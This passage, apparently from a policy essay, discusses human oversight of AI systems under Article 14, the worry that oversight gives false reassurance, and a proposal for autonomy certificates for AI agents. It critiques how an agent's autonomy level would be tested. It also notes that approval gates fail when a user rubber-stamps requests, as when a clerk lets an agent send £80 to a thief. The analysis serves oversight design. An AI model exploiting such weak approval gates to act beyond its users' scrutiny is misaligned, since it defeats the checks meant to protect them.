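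This reply is a good reason to keep the mandates, but it doesn't answer Green's point about false reassurance, because the power to intervene doesn't protect anyone from errors that go unnoticed. The two positions conflict mainly when an agency argues that a system is safe because a reviewer is present. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before adoption. An agency could provide evidence about oversight by measuring the catch rate at realistic prevalence. The law could impose all these requirements and also guarantee the reviewer's authority.

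### Autonomy certificates

Article 14 regulates a system's design and the people overseeing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes an autonomy certificate that would limit the agent's freedom directly. The certificate would state the highest of the paper's five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it.

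The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, would then run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. The developer would have to renew it after changes, though the body could handle minor updates quickly.

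To find an agent's level, the evaluator would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level five, where the user only observes. If it fell short, the evaluator would allow approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on until the agent reached that rate. The least help it needed would determine its level.

This test doesn't fit the proposal well, because the least help an agent needs to succeed largely measures capability, which the five levels are meant to keep separate from autonomy. A capable agent designed to ask before every payment might pass without help if the evaluator let it skip the questions, but fail if it waited for an answer. The success rate also has the same limits as any approval gate.

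The risk at a given certified level would also depend on the user whose role the certificate describes. According to the proposal, an agent that needs a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none, if the user readily approves. The first agent would be certified at level four and the second at level five, but with a clerk who approves everything, both would send the same £80 to the thief. To account for this, the certifying body would have to test the clerk along with the agent, and repeat the test when the shop replaced her or doubled her workload.
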